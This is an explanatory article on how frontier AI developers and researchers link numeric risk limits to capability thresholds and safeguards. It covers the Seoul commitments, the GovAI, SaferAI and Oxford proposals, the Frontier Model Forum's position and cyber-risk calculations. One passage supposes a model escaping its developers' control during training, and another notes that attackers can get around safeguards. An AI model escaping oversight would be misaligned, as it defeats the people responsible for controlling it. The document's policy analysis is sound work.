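# Using numeric risk thresholds to set capability thresholds for frontier AI

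## What is a two-tier scheme of risk and capability thresholds?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Some of their abilities could help people do great damage, for instance by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Developers and governments have responded by setting thresholds, which are limits fixed in advance that determine when a model needs extra protection or must not be released.

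A two-tier scheme sets thresholds for both risk and capability. The upper tier is a limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster of a given size. The lower tier is a list of model capabilities that call for safeguards. Only the lower tier creates duties directly. A developer tests for the capabilities, and the results determine what it must do. The risk limit is supposed to guide where the capability thresholds are set, but people can choose those thresholds on other grounds and add a risk number afterwards. It is hard for outsiders to tell which happened.

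### Risk, thresholds and safeguards

ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether that effect is good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it more narrowly as the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) prioritises the safety definition for frontier AI because the main objective there is to protect human life. Thresholds for AI risk also depend on this definition.

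A risk threshold should state both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 1,000,000 deaths have the same expected toll of one death, but a society might well accept one and refuse the other.

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk in these terms. It is numeric when the probability, the severity or both are numbers. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, cites an example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. A probability limit needs a unit such as the flight hour to be meaningful. A limit for AI could apply to one model for one year or to all of a company's models together, and the same figure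 would be much stricter if it covered all the models.

A capability threshold is a predefined level of model capability at which additional safeguards become necessary. For example, OpenAI has set one at the point where a model can give novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) the help they need to create known biological or chemical threats. This wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' published policies by METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models. Such a policy, which specifies which capabilities trigger which safeguards, is called a safety framework.

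Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get out of a model or keep thieves from copying it. One example is a classifier, a separate model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to keeping classifiers among its protections once a model reaches the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of the company's 2026 policy.

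In a two-tier scheme, a numeric risk threshold could affect both where the capability threshold is set and how strong the safeguards must be. The capability threshold marks the point at which a model would pose unacceptable risk without safeguards. The safeguards must then bring the residual risk, the risk that remains once they are in place, back below the risk threshold.

Compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, serve only as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, and leaves the choice of safeguards to later tests. Capable models can fall below such a threshold. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including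 some that advanced the frontier.

### Direct and indirect use

In a two-tier scheme, a developer normally uses a risk threshold indirectly. It works out in advance which capabilities would push the risk past the threshold, sets these as capability thresholds, and from then on tests only for those capabilities. A developer using the risk threshold directly would instead estimate the risk of a particular release and compare the estimate with the threshold. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) drew this distinction between direct and indirect use in 2024.

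To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer has set a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that help from one of its models leads to a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. All the figures here are invented. The developer wants to release a new model in the spring.

On the direct route, the work starts when the model is nearly ready. Analysts build a risk model, which maps the steps from the model's capabilities to the harm. For each step they make an estimate, such as how many people might attempt an attack, how much the model would raise their chance of success, and how many of them the planned safeguards would stop. The estimated risk is 1 in 2,000 per year, five times the limit. The developer adds a stricter classifier and restricts access for new accounts, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 20,000, so the release goes ahead. The analysts repeat the whole process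 for the next model in the autumn.

On the indirect route, the developer did most of that reasoning a year earlier. It asked what a model would have to be able to do for the yearly chance to exceed 1 in 10,000 without safeguards. It concluded that the risk would pass that limit once a model could guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through the production of a known pathogen. It recorded this as a capability threshold, together with the safeguards that would, by the same reasoning, bring the risk back under the limit. In the spring, the developer only has to run a test. Volunteers with the right background attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, some with the model's help and some without. If the model's users do well enough, the listed safeguards become mandatory before release; otherwise, the model can be released without them. Nobody estimates the probability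 of an attack at this stage, and the 1 in 10,000 figure was used, if at all, only when the developer set the threshold and chose the safeguards.

The routes can give different answers about the same model. Suppose the developer decides at the last moment to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run it without a classifier. A direct estimate of risk would rise. The capability test would give the same result because the model's capabilities have not changed, and the added danger would count only if the people who wrote the threshold had foreseen it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after deployment. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, nonetheless describes them as an effective compromise, because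 frontier AI has little accident history from which to estimate probabilities and may fail in ways that nobody has seen before, whereas anyone with access to a model can test what it does.

That advantage has shrunk. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the running log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that the judgement required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Capability tests that depend on subjective judgement have some of the weakness that led developers to avoid risk estimates.

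Indirect use also does not remove the conflict of interest. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) raises the concern that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below a risk threshold. A company under commercial pressure can do much the same with a capability threshold. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Indirect use does at least separate the decisions in time, since a developer that sets its threshold a year ahead does not yet know which of its products the threshold will delay.

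### The Seoul commitments

The relation between the tiers became a practical matter in May 2024, when sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model unless it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds.

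This language describes an upper tier, a level of risk that nobody should exceed, but the signatories did not have to express that level in terms of risk. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, allows a company to define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other relevant factors. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

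A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which the level of risk would be severe without mitigation, and to define the model capabilities that could pose severe risks. They mentioned both tiers in one sentence but did not explain how to get from one to the other. According to the OECD, several experts who met in Paris the following February raised the difficulty of translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

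Most companies were free to choose their metric and chose capabilities. METR counted twelve published safety frameworks by December 2025, and nine of them had capability thresholds. Companies chose capabilities partly because they are easier to measure. Many also modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy of September 2023, the first of its kind, which already had capability levels, and this probably influenced their choice.

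Some of these frameworks refer to an upper tier without stating one. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the safeguards attached to each capability threshold "are intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels", but the policy does not specify those levels. In one sense every capability threshold implies an acceptable level of risk, because a developer that releases models below the threshold without extra safeguards has accepted whatever risk those models carry. If the developer stated that level as a number, other people could dispute it.

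Practice has since moved some way towards assessing risk directly. Anthropic's February 2026 policy keeps capability thresholds but adds Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall risk from its models and the marginal risk they add to a stated baseline. A developer can therefore use capability thresholds and also assess risk directly, but this makes it no easier to tell whether a limit on risk influenced the capability thresholds.

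### Three questions about the upper tier

Three questions help to judge whether the upper tier of a scheme has any effect on the lower one:

1. Would a different risk number have produced a different capability threshold?
2. Do new risk estimates move the threshold?
3. Can an outsider retrace the derivation?

Suppose the imagined developer had set its limit at 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it really derived its capability threshold from the limit, the stricter limit should have changed the result, perhaps by lowering the threshold from help with the whole process to help with a single difficult laboratory step, or by requiring stronger safeguards. If a hundredfold change leaves both the threshold and the safeguards the same, the limit had no influence. Smaller changes prove little because capability levels are coarse, and halving the limit may well lead to the same level. Nobody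 can observe what the developer would have done under a different limit, so the evidence has to be a calculation that uses the limit as an input.

A developer can also set capability thresholds without a numeric risk threshold. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause such harm. The thresholds depend on which harms count as severe, and their definition includes no maximum probability.

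Outsiders can test whether a developer sets its capability thresholds from a fixed risk limit by watching whether the thresholds or safeguards change when new evidence changes the estimate of risk. A new trial might show that novices gain twice as much from a model as the developer had assumed. If the limit stays the same, the developer should then lower the capability threshold or strengthen its safeguards. Better screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA might make an attack harder, which could justify the reverse. Revision by itself is weak evidence, since developers revise their thresholds for many reasons. According to its log, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels in March 2025, and in May 2026 it revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That is a sensible reason, but it concerns what the threshold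 describes, and the entry includes no new estimate of how likely the harm is.

An auditor could confirm that a model scores below the pass mark on a biology test without learning why the pass mark was set there. The Seoul text covers both the explanation of a threshold and its breach, and the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* likewise lists justification and external verification among the qualities that thresholds should have. To retrace how a capability threshold was derived, an outsider would need the risk number, the steps that lead from capability to harm, the estimate for each step and the evidence behind the estimates.

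Even the simpler checks are seldom easy to make with published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined all its peers' best current practices would score only 54%.

Some of the missing detail may have to stay confidential, because a precise account of which laboratory steps stop most would-be attackers would help an attacker. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold information that would increase risk, but they should still share it with trusted actors such as their home governments. The outsider who retraces a derivation could therefore be a government institute with access to the confidential version.

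## What did the proposals of 2024 and 2025 recommend?

In June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, three researchers at GovAI proposed a way to connect the two tiers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. (The OECD's account of the Paris discussions has the same title but is a separate document.) Later proposals kept parts of this sequence but differ on how firmly the risk number should bind a company, particularly when the company estimates that its capability thresholds allow too much risk.

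### GovAI's case for a risk number

Koessler and colleagues give the example of a cybercrime risk threshold, which might limit the percentage-point increase in the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage. They leave the size of the increase and the amount of damage blank. This threshold limits marginal risk because it applies to an increase rather than to the total risk from cybercrime.

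The proposals describe risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, because people want to prevent deaths and losses, and a model's capabilities matter only so far as they lead to such harm. A capability threshold such as "can help a novice make a known pathogen" doesn't explain why safeguards should start at that ability and not at a lesser one. If the developer derives it from a risk threshold, they can explain that the chance of an attack stays within the limit below that level of capability.

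Numeric risk estimates also make different dangers comparable. A company might spend heavily on preventing biological misuse while its model does more expected harm through ransomware. Estimating both risks in a common unit could reveal this imbalance, which separate capability thresholds would not, and the company could then move money and staff to where they prevent more harm.

Setting the limit early also guards against motivated reasoning once a model is finished and competitors are close behind. Because the limit specifies only the result, the company can choose whichever safeguards achieve it most cheaply and replace them when better ones appear. The company also needs evidence that it is within the limit, which gives it a reason to pay for trials and threat research it might otherwise skip.

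The main objection to numeric risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this, so for now they recommend using risk estimates to set capability thresholds rather than to decide directly whether to release a model. A company setting capability thresholds can take its time, consult outside experts and add a margin of caution, whereas an estimate that decides a release has to be accurate by the time of that decision. Companies that abandoned risk estimates would still be guessing, because every capability threshold implies a judgement about risk.

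Limits on deaths also face a moral objection, because someone must decide how many deaths are tolerable and nobody elected AI companies to do that. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds. But until regulators do so, a company is still making that decision even if it declines to name a figure.

The incentive to underestimate risk is a further objection. The obvious remedy is outside review, which capability tests need for the same reason.

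Quantitative scores can also hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare risks in different fields, according to Ziosi and colleagues. GovAI recommends addressing this by giving such numbers limited weight in decisions.

### Inform, not determine

In GovAI's scheme, risk thresholds inform a company's decisions but do not determine them. The company considers its risk estimates along with other evidence, and relies mainly on its capability thresholds to make decisions. This leaves it a lot of freedom. Koessler and colleagues even allow it to keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own risk estimates.

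The imagined developer above has a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on the chance of a biological attack. If a new study led its analysts to estimate that a model just below the capability threshold would carry a yearly risk of 1 in 3,000 without extra safeguards, then by that estimate the threshold would permit about three times as much risk as the limit allows. Under GovAI's proposal, the developer could leave the capability threshold unchanged.

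Keeping the threshold in place is defensible if the new estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, since the true risk might still be well within the limit. A stable threshold also has some value because outsiders can hold a company to it, whereas a company that revises its thresholds after every new estimate will find occasions to loosen them. But the developer used an equally uncertain estimate to set the threshold originally. If that estimate was good enough for that, a better-informed one seems good enough to justify moving the threshold.

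The allowance would be easier to defend if a company could tighten a threshold on weak evidence but loosen it only on strong evidence, so that uncertainty led to more caution. Without some such rule, a company can follow GovAI's three steps faithfully and still set capability thresholds that its risk number does not constrain. Koessler and colleagues see the arrangement as temporary and would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable.

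### SaferAI's risk tolerance and paired indicators

In February 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, proposed a stricter scheme in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI calls the risk threshold a "risk tolerance" and defines it as a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. It prefers to state this as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, it would describe the harm in words and put a number only on the probability. Its example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This illustrative figure is generous, since it would permit about one such event a decade.

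The developer then translates the tolerance into things it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get past them. The thresholds for these indicators come in pairs. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the KCI threshold. Capability thresholds are the most important kind of KRI threshold in this scheme, but Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for changes outside the model, such as growing use of language models by criminals.

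They divide KCIs into three groups. Containment indicators measure how hard the model is to steal or otherwise obtain, and deployment indicators measure how well the safeguards prevent misuse and accidents. The third group is for models so capable that tests can no longer show they are harmless. For these, the developer would need positive evidence of safety, for instance from examining the model's internal workings. As of early 2025, no method could provide a strong guarantee of safety for such models.

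A risk model links the indicators to the tolerance, and experts estimate its steps. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. For example, the experts might work out which hacking tasks an AI model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form the benchmark. A score on it would correspond to a definite change in real-world risk, whereas an ordinary benchmark shows only that one model is better than another.

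Campos and colleagues argue that for any tolerance and KRI threshold, there is a minimum KCI threshold that keeps the risk within the tolerance. More generally, any two of these three quantities determine the third. A developer that knows its tolerance and the strength of its safeguards can therefore work out how capable a model it may build. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks and developers can more easily vary capabilities. An outsider could also use a company's capability thresholds and safeguards to calculate the risk that the company has in effect accepted.

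This is the strongest link between the tiers in any of the proposals, because changing the tolerance must change either the capability threshold or the safeguards. But it depends on an agreed risk model. Two analysts who disagree about how many criminals would use an AI model will calculate different safeguards from the same tolerance and test score. Campos and colleagues also let a developer divide the tolerance among capabilities, perhaps allotting more to coding and less to biology. The calculation for any one capability therefore can't be completed until the developer has set that capability's share.

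Campos and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a fictional rule based on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The security level comes from a five-level scale for protecting model weights, published by the research organisation RAND. The rule as printed concerns damages "below $500M", but Campos and colleagues must have meant "above", because the printed version would limit the chance of small losses and ignore large ones.

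Even with the right word, the example is incomplete. Security level 3 makes the model harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from using it to attack someone. The rule would also need a deployment indicator to limit the total risk of damage. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that quantitative links between capabilities and risks remain hard to establish, and they conclude that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance.

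Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the best scores on Cybench have reached about 93%. They reject the benchmark as an indicator because it can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. A developer using the fictional rule would have crossed the 60% mark and would now need a harder test to decide when level 3 was no longer enough.

If the safeguards cannot meet the required KCI threshold, development must stop until they can. This is stricter than refusing to release a finished model. Campos and colleagues argue that a model may already be dangerous during training, for example if it escapes its developers' control, and that thieves can steal it before release. To make a halt less likely, they want developers to do most of the work before the final training run. Developers can forecast a model's abilities from the computing power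 and data they plan to use, and prepare the safeguards those abilities will require.

Under this scheme, the imagined developer would have to lower its lax capability threshold or strengthen the safeguards that apply below it, because a yearly risk of 1 in 3,000 exceeds the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. If it could do neither, it would have to stop.

### Oxford's risk tiers

In June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The memo proposes sorting AI systems into bands of expected harm, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with particular safeguards for each band. Although the memo calls these bands risk tiers, they would all belong to the upper tier of a two-tier scheme.

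The boundaries depend on both probability and severity. In one example, society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance.

Caputo and colleagues recommend quantitative tiers wherever modelling allows. They expect this to work for cybersecurity, where years of incident data provide a baseline. AI-assisted attacks will also probably hit weak systems before well-defended ones, so analysts can learn from small harms before large ones occur. Other risks are harder to quantify. Losing control of an AI system could have such varied outcomes that estimates of severity mean little, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all.

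Where numbers don't work, the memo recommends basing tiers on representative scenarios. The top tier would be a scenario occurring in full, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. The memo recommends basing tiers on capabilities only where scenarios don't work either. This ranking is close to the reverse of current practice, which Caputo and colleagues do not expect to change quickly. They think capability tests will remain the baseline for judging risk, but want developers to add information about who might misuse a model and how easily they could get past its safeguards. Governments may have to supply some of this information, since AI companies are badly placed to survey terrorist groups.

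Because tiers depend on estimated risk, a system can move to a higher tier without changing. For example, if someone discovers a new way around a model's safeguards, the risk rises and the developer must respond. Developers should therefore classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release.

The memo accounts for unreliable estimates by adding safety buffers, so that a system whose estimated risk falls just short of a boundary would go into the higher tier. It recommends wider buffers where measurement is poor and even wider ones in the more dangerous tiers, where a developer should also need stronger evidence to narrow them. Uncertainty thus leads to stricter treatment, whereas under GovAI's proposal it can be a reason to keep a lax threshold.

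Caputo and colleagues leave open how a regulator should set safeguard requirements. The regulator could give each company a risk budget and let it find the cheapest way to stay within it, which would reward companies for inventing better safeguards. Or the regulator could prescribe safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues see a case for prescription while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk. Under either approach, a company should not deploy a system if safeguards cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level. The risk from some very capable systems might stay too high whatever the company did, because attackers can currently remove or get around the safeguards.

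Caputo and colleagues would concentrate on harm for now, because they consider benefits even harder to measure than risks. If that changes, a system's benefits could eventually count in its favour, and might even justify releasing it in a high tier.

The memo's fifteen authors include Schuett of GovAI and Campos, Papadatos and Murray of SaferAI. The three documents agree partly because a small group of researchers developed the same idea, so the memo does not independently confirm the earlier proposals.

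### The Frontier Model Forum's caution

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, was less enthusiastic about risk thresholds. In its February 2025 brief, it accepted that they offer the most direct link between risk and its effect on society, but called them "currently challenging to implement" and settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. It thought risk thresholds could provide a more direct basis for decisions if robust methods of estimating risk appeared.

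The Forum thus describes the same problem as GovAI but does not ask its members to adopt GovAI's remedy. Koessler and colleagues want companies to write down a risk threshold now and use it, cautiously, to set their capability thresholds. The Forum says that acceptable levels of risk should come from a discussion among many parties, and that how to use different types of threshold together is still unresolved.

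It does suggest a possible way to connect the tiers, taken from Meta's safety framework. To set an outcome-based threshold, developers list intolerable outcomes and the scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause them, then test whether the model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios. This ties capabilities to specific harms without requiring a probability, so it could better justify a capability threshold, but it doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's follow-up survey of developers' practices, *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), found that risks, threat models and thresholds still varied between frameworks.

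In late 2024, experts were lukewarm about using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, led by Schuett, 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They clearly agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (an average of 1.22), but agreed less strongly that risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds (0.56). As a basis for capability thresholds, they preferred threat models, which describe how harm could come about (1.05, compared with 0.54 for risk thresholds).

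Private-sector participants were less supportive than others of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, with an average score of −0.08 against 0.70. They made up only about a fifth of the participants who stated their sector, so the exact gap is uncertain. But their companies would have to do the work, and on average they did not support this step, on which GovAI's and SaferAI's schemes depend. The experts as a whole were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule, such as a ban on deployment.

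### How the four proposals compare

| Proposal | Who sets the risk number | How strictly it binds | What triggers duties | What happens when the tiers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI: Koessler and colleagues | Companies for now; ultimately regulators | It informs decisions but does not determine them | Mainly capability thresholds | The company may keep a capability threshold that its estimates show to be too lax |
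| SaferAI: Campos and colleagues | Regulators in principle; developers until regulators act | Developers commit not to exceed it | A KRI threshold, usually a level of capability | Developers must adjust the thresholds or safeguards, and halt development if the safeguards fall short |
| Oxford: Caputo and colleagues | Governments and the public | No deployment if risk remains unacceptable | The system's risk tier, based on numbers where possible, then scenarios, then capabilities | The system moves to a higher risk tier and needs more safeguards |
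| Frontier Model Forum | A discussion among many parties | It does not bind yet | Capability thresholds | The question remains open |

Only GovAI and SaferAI proposed full two-tier schemes. Oxford's memo ties duties to estimated risk where possible, which makes separate capability thresholds less important. The Forum keeps the lower tier and postpones the upper one.

None of the four documents recommends a figure for acceptable AI risk. Their numbers are either left blank or given as illustrations. Campos et al. and Caputo et al. both prefer that governments set the figure. Until then, SaferAI wants companies to publish their own tolerance, after consulting the public and justifying any significant departure from the norms of other industries. No developer had stated a tolerance in that form by February 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that this was still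 true in December 2025.

### Proposals since late 2025

Newer work has mostly focused on the calculation that connects the tiers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops SaferAI's idea of risk indicators into a procedure. It accepts a benchmark as an indicator only if the tasks are relevant to the risk model and the best models have not already reached near-perfect scores. It also considers uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others. A developer could see immediately how a new trial affected its risk estimate, but would still have to decide whether to move its threshold.

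Work on choosing the number has advanced less. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should decide on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that engineers and companies certifying their own products cannot decide for them. It found that no major jurisdiction had done this. Its examples, such as medical triage and collision avoidance, are narrower than the disasters that concern frontier developers, but even for these it found no accident record from which to derive a limit.

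The closest thing to a trial of GovAI's second step came in July 2026, when Anterola and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For cyber risk, they explicitly followed GovAI's approach. They used $1 billion of additional harm per year as a reference point, adapting the figure from a California law on frontier AI that applies it to a single incident. They then estimated how much harm a model would add if anyone could use it through a public service. Their central estimate was about $68 billion a year for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026.

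Anterola and colleagues base their proposed capability threshold on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, rather than on this calculation. They would require enhanced safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero under fixed test conditions. No model had done so before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in six of ten in the latest evaluation. Anterola and colleagues write that the threshold's justification "does not depend on the dollar calculation" and would still hold if the harm estimates were revised. They prefer a threshold based on a visible change in what models can do, because a line between zero and more than zero is harder to dispute than a particular percentage.

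They did not reach a risk number in the other two fields. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too limited to support a quantitative threshold. For automated AI research, they proposed a threshold based on whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond its previous trend, rather than on expected harm.

In the cyber case, the $1 billion limit determines how strong the safeguards must be. To stay within it, a company would have to reduce its model's effective exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of what public access would create. With a limit of $500 million, the target falls to about 0.74%. In SaferAI's terms, the limit sets the KCI threshold but doesn't change the KRI threshold. Anterola and colleagues call these percentages illustrative because the figures depend on the team's own assumptions about attack rates and safeguards. They are more confident that public access would exceed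 the $1 billion limit, which holds across their full baseline range of $100 billion to $1 trillion in cybercrime damage a year.

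## How is a capability threshold derived from a risk number?

In the cyber analysis by Anterola and colleagues, the $1 billion limit affected only the safeguards, but in a full derivation it would also determine the capability threshold. The developer states the limit precisely, builds a model that estimates risk at each capability level, and looks for the highest level at which the estimate stays within the limit. Koessler and colleagues outline these steps but give no numerical example.

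### Stating the limit

A limit such as "no more than a 1% chance of a serious cyberattack" is too vague to calculate with. The developer has to specify the harm, the period, the territory and the baseline, and each choice can change the capability threshold.

A limit could apply to a single large event or to total yearly harm. Of the $68 billion in yearly damage that Anterola and colleagues estimate, about $50 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, which do little damage individually. A limit on total yearly damage would include these crimes, but a limit on the chance of one attack costing over $500 million would not, so the same model could exceed one limit and stay within the other. The developer also has to decide which consequences count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover direct harms, such as an attack by someone using the model,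 but not indirect ones, such as harm to workers displaced by AI.

One view is that a 12-month period for measuring risk might suit AI because it matches the business cycle. But developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a 12-month limit could miss an attack that someone began planning with a model's help. The period also changes what a risk number means, since a 1% chance per year is about 0.08% per month.

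A capability threshold depends partly on the territory the risk limit covers. US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a power plant and to the wider population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues say a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world, because companies sell their services globally and a cyberattack can hit any connected system. If a developer counted only attacks in its home country, it would estimate a lower risk and so set a higher capability threshold under the same limit.

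For dangers that already exist without AI, the limit usually applies to marginal risk, which is the increase over a baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The developer must also say whether the baseline includes the AI models that people can already use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, uses a world with little or no AI as its baseline and estimates the risks in that world mainly from historical data. That world is becoming harder to observe because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, attackers increasingly use AI in ways that are not obvious to others. Researchers may have to rely on trials with volunteers instead of historical data.

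### From capability to risk

The next step is to build a risk model. For a cyberattack, Murray and colleagues estimate how many groups would attempt it, how often each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do. They make these estimates separately for each scenario, a combination of attacker, target and method. Their lists for cybercrime produce 560 combinations, so they model only a small set they consider representative.

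An attack usually has several steps, and the attacker must complete all of them. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier ones. If an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack well and a 0.1% chance of carrying out the plan, the overall chance is 0.05%. A model that made the planning perfect could only double this to 0.1%, because nearly everyone would still fail at the second step. A capability threshold should therefore be based on how much a model helps with the steps where most attackers fail. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, where language models mostly help with information while physical work and practical laboratory skill remain obstacles.

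An attacker who can try several routes is more likely to succeed than one limited to a single route. If a network has two independent ways in and each works 30% of the time, an attacker who tries both has a 51% chance of getting in (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Leaving a route out of the risk estimate makes the risk look lower than it is, which makes the capability threshold too lax.

The damage estimate must also match the limit. A limit on attacks costing over $500 million requires an estimate of the probability that damage exceeds that figure, which the average damage may not reflect. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures uncertainty about averages and probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. They advise modelling such events separately.

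Safeguards enter the calculation by reducing the help that attackers actually get. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a single multiplier. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service, below 1 if access is restricted to vetted customers, and can be above 1 if the weights are published.

The result is an estimate of risk, R(c, m), for a model with capability c and safeguards m. If the limit applies to marginal risk, then:

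R(c, m) = annual chance of the harm with the model − annual chance in the baseline

If L is the limit, the capability threshold for a given set of safeguards is:

T(m) = the highest c at which R(c, m) ≤ L

This assumes that risk rises with capability. If the estimates rise and fall as capability increases, the developer should take the highest level for which its estimate and those for all lower levels are within the limit.

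The developer first calculates T with no special safeguards. If a model exceeds T, the developer looks for safeguards m that bring R(c, m) back to L or less. Those safeguards are sufficient only up to their own threshold, T(m). Repeating the calculation gives a series of capability levels and the safeguards each one requires, like the paired KRI and KCI thresholds in SaferAI's scheme.

### Choosing a test score

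Capability can't be measured directly, so c has to be something like a test score. To connect scores to risk, Murray and colleagues rank a test's tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine a model that can solve it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Drawing a line through the estimates gives a probability for the scores in between. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine types of cyberattack, using scores on Cybench and BountyBench, another test of hacking skills.

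Murray and colleagues look for benchmarks that have relevant tasks, leave room for better models to score higher, and are respected by other researchers. They prefer a few realistic tasks to many multiple-choice questions, because experts can more easily picture what a model that solved the realistic tasks could do. Trials with human volunteers give fuller evidence, but Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks mainly because such trials are expensive. Trial results also apply only to the model tested, which a better one may soon replace.

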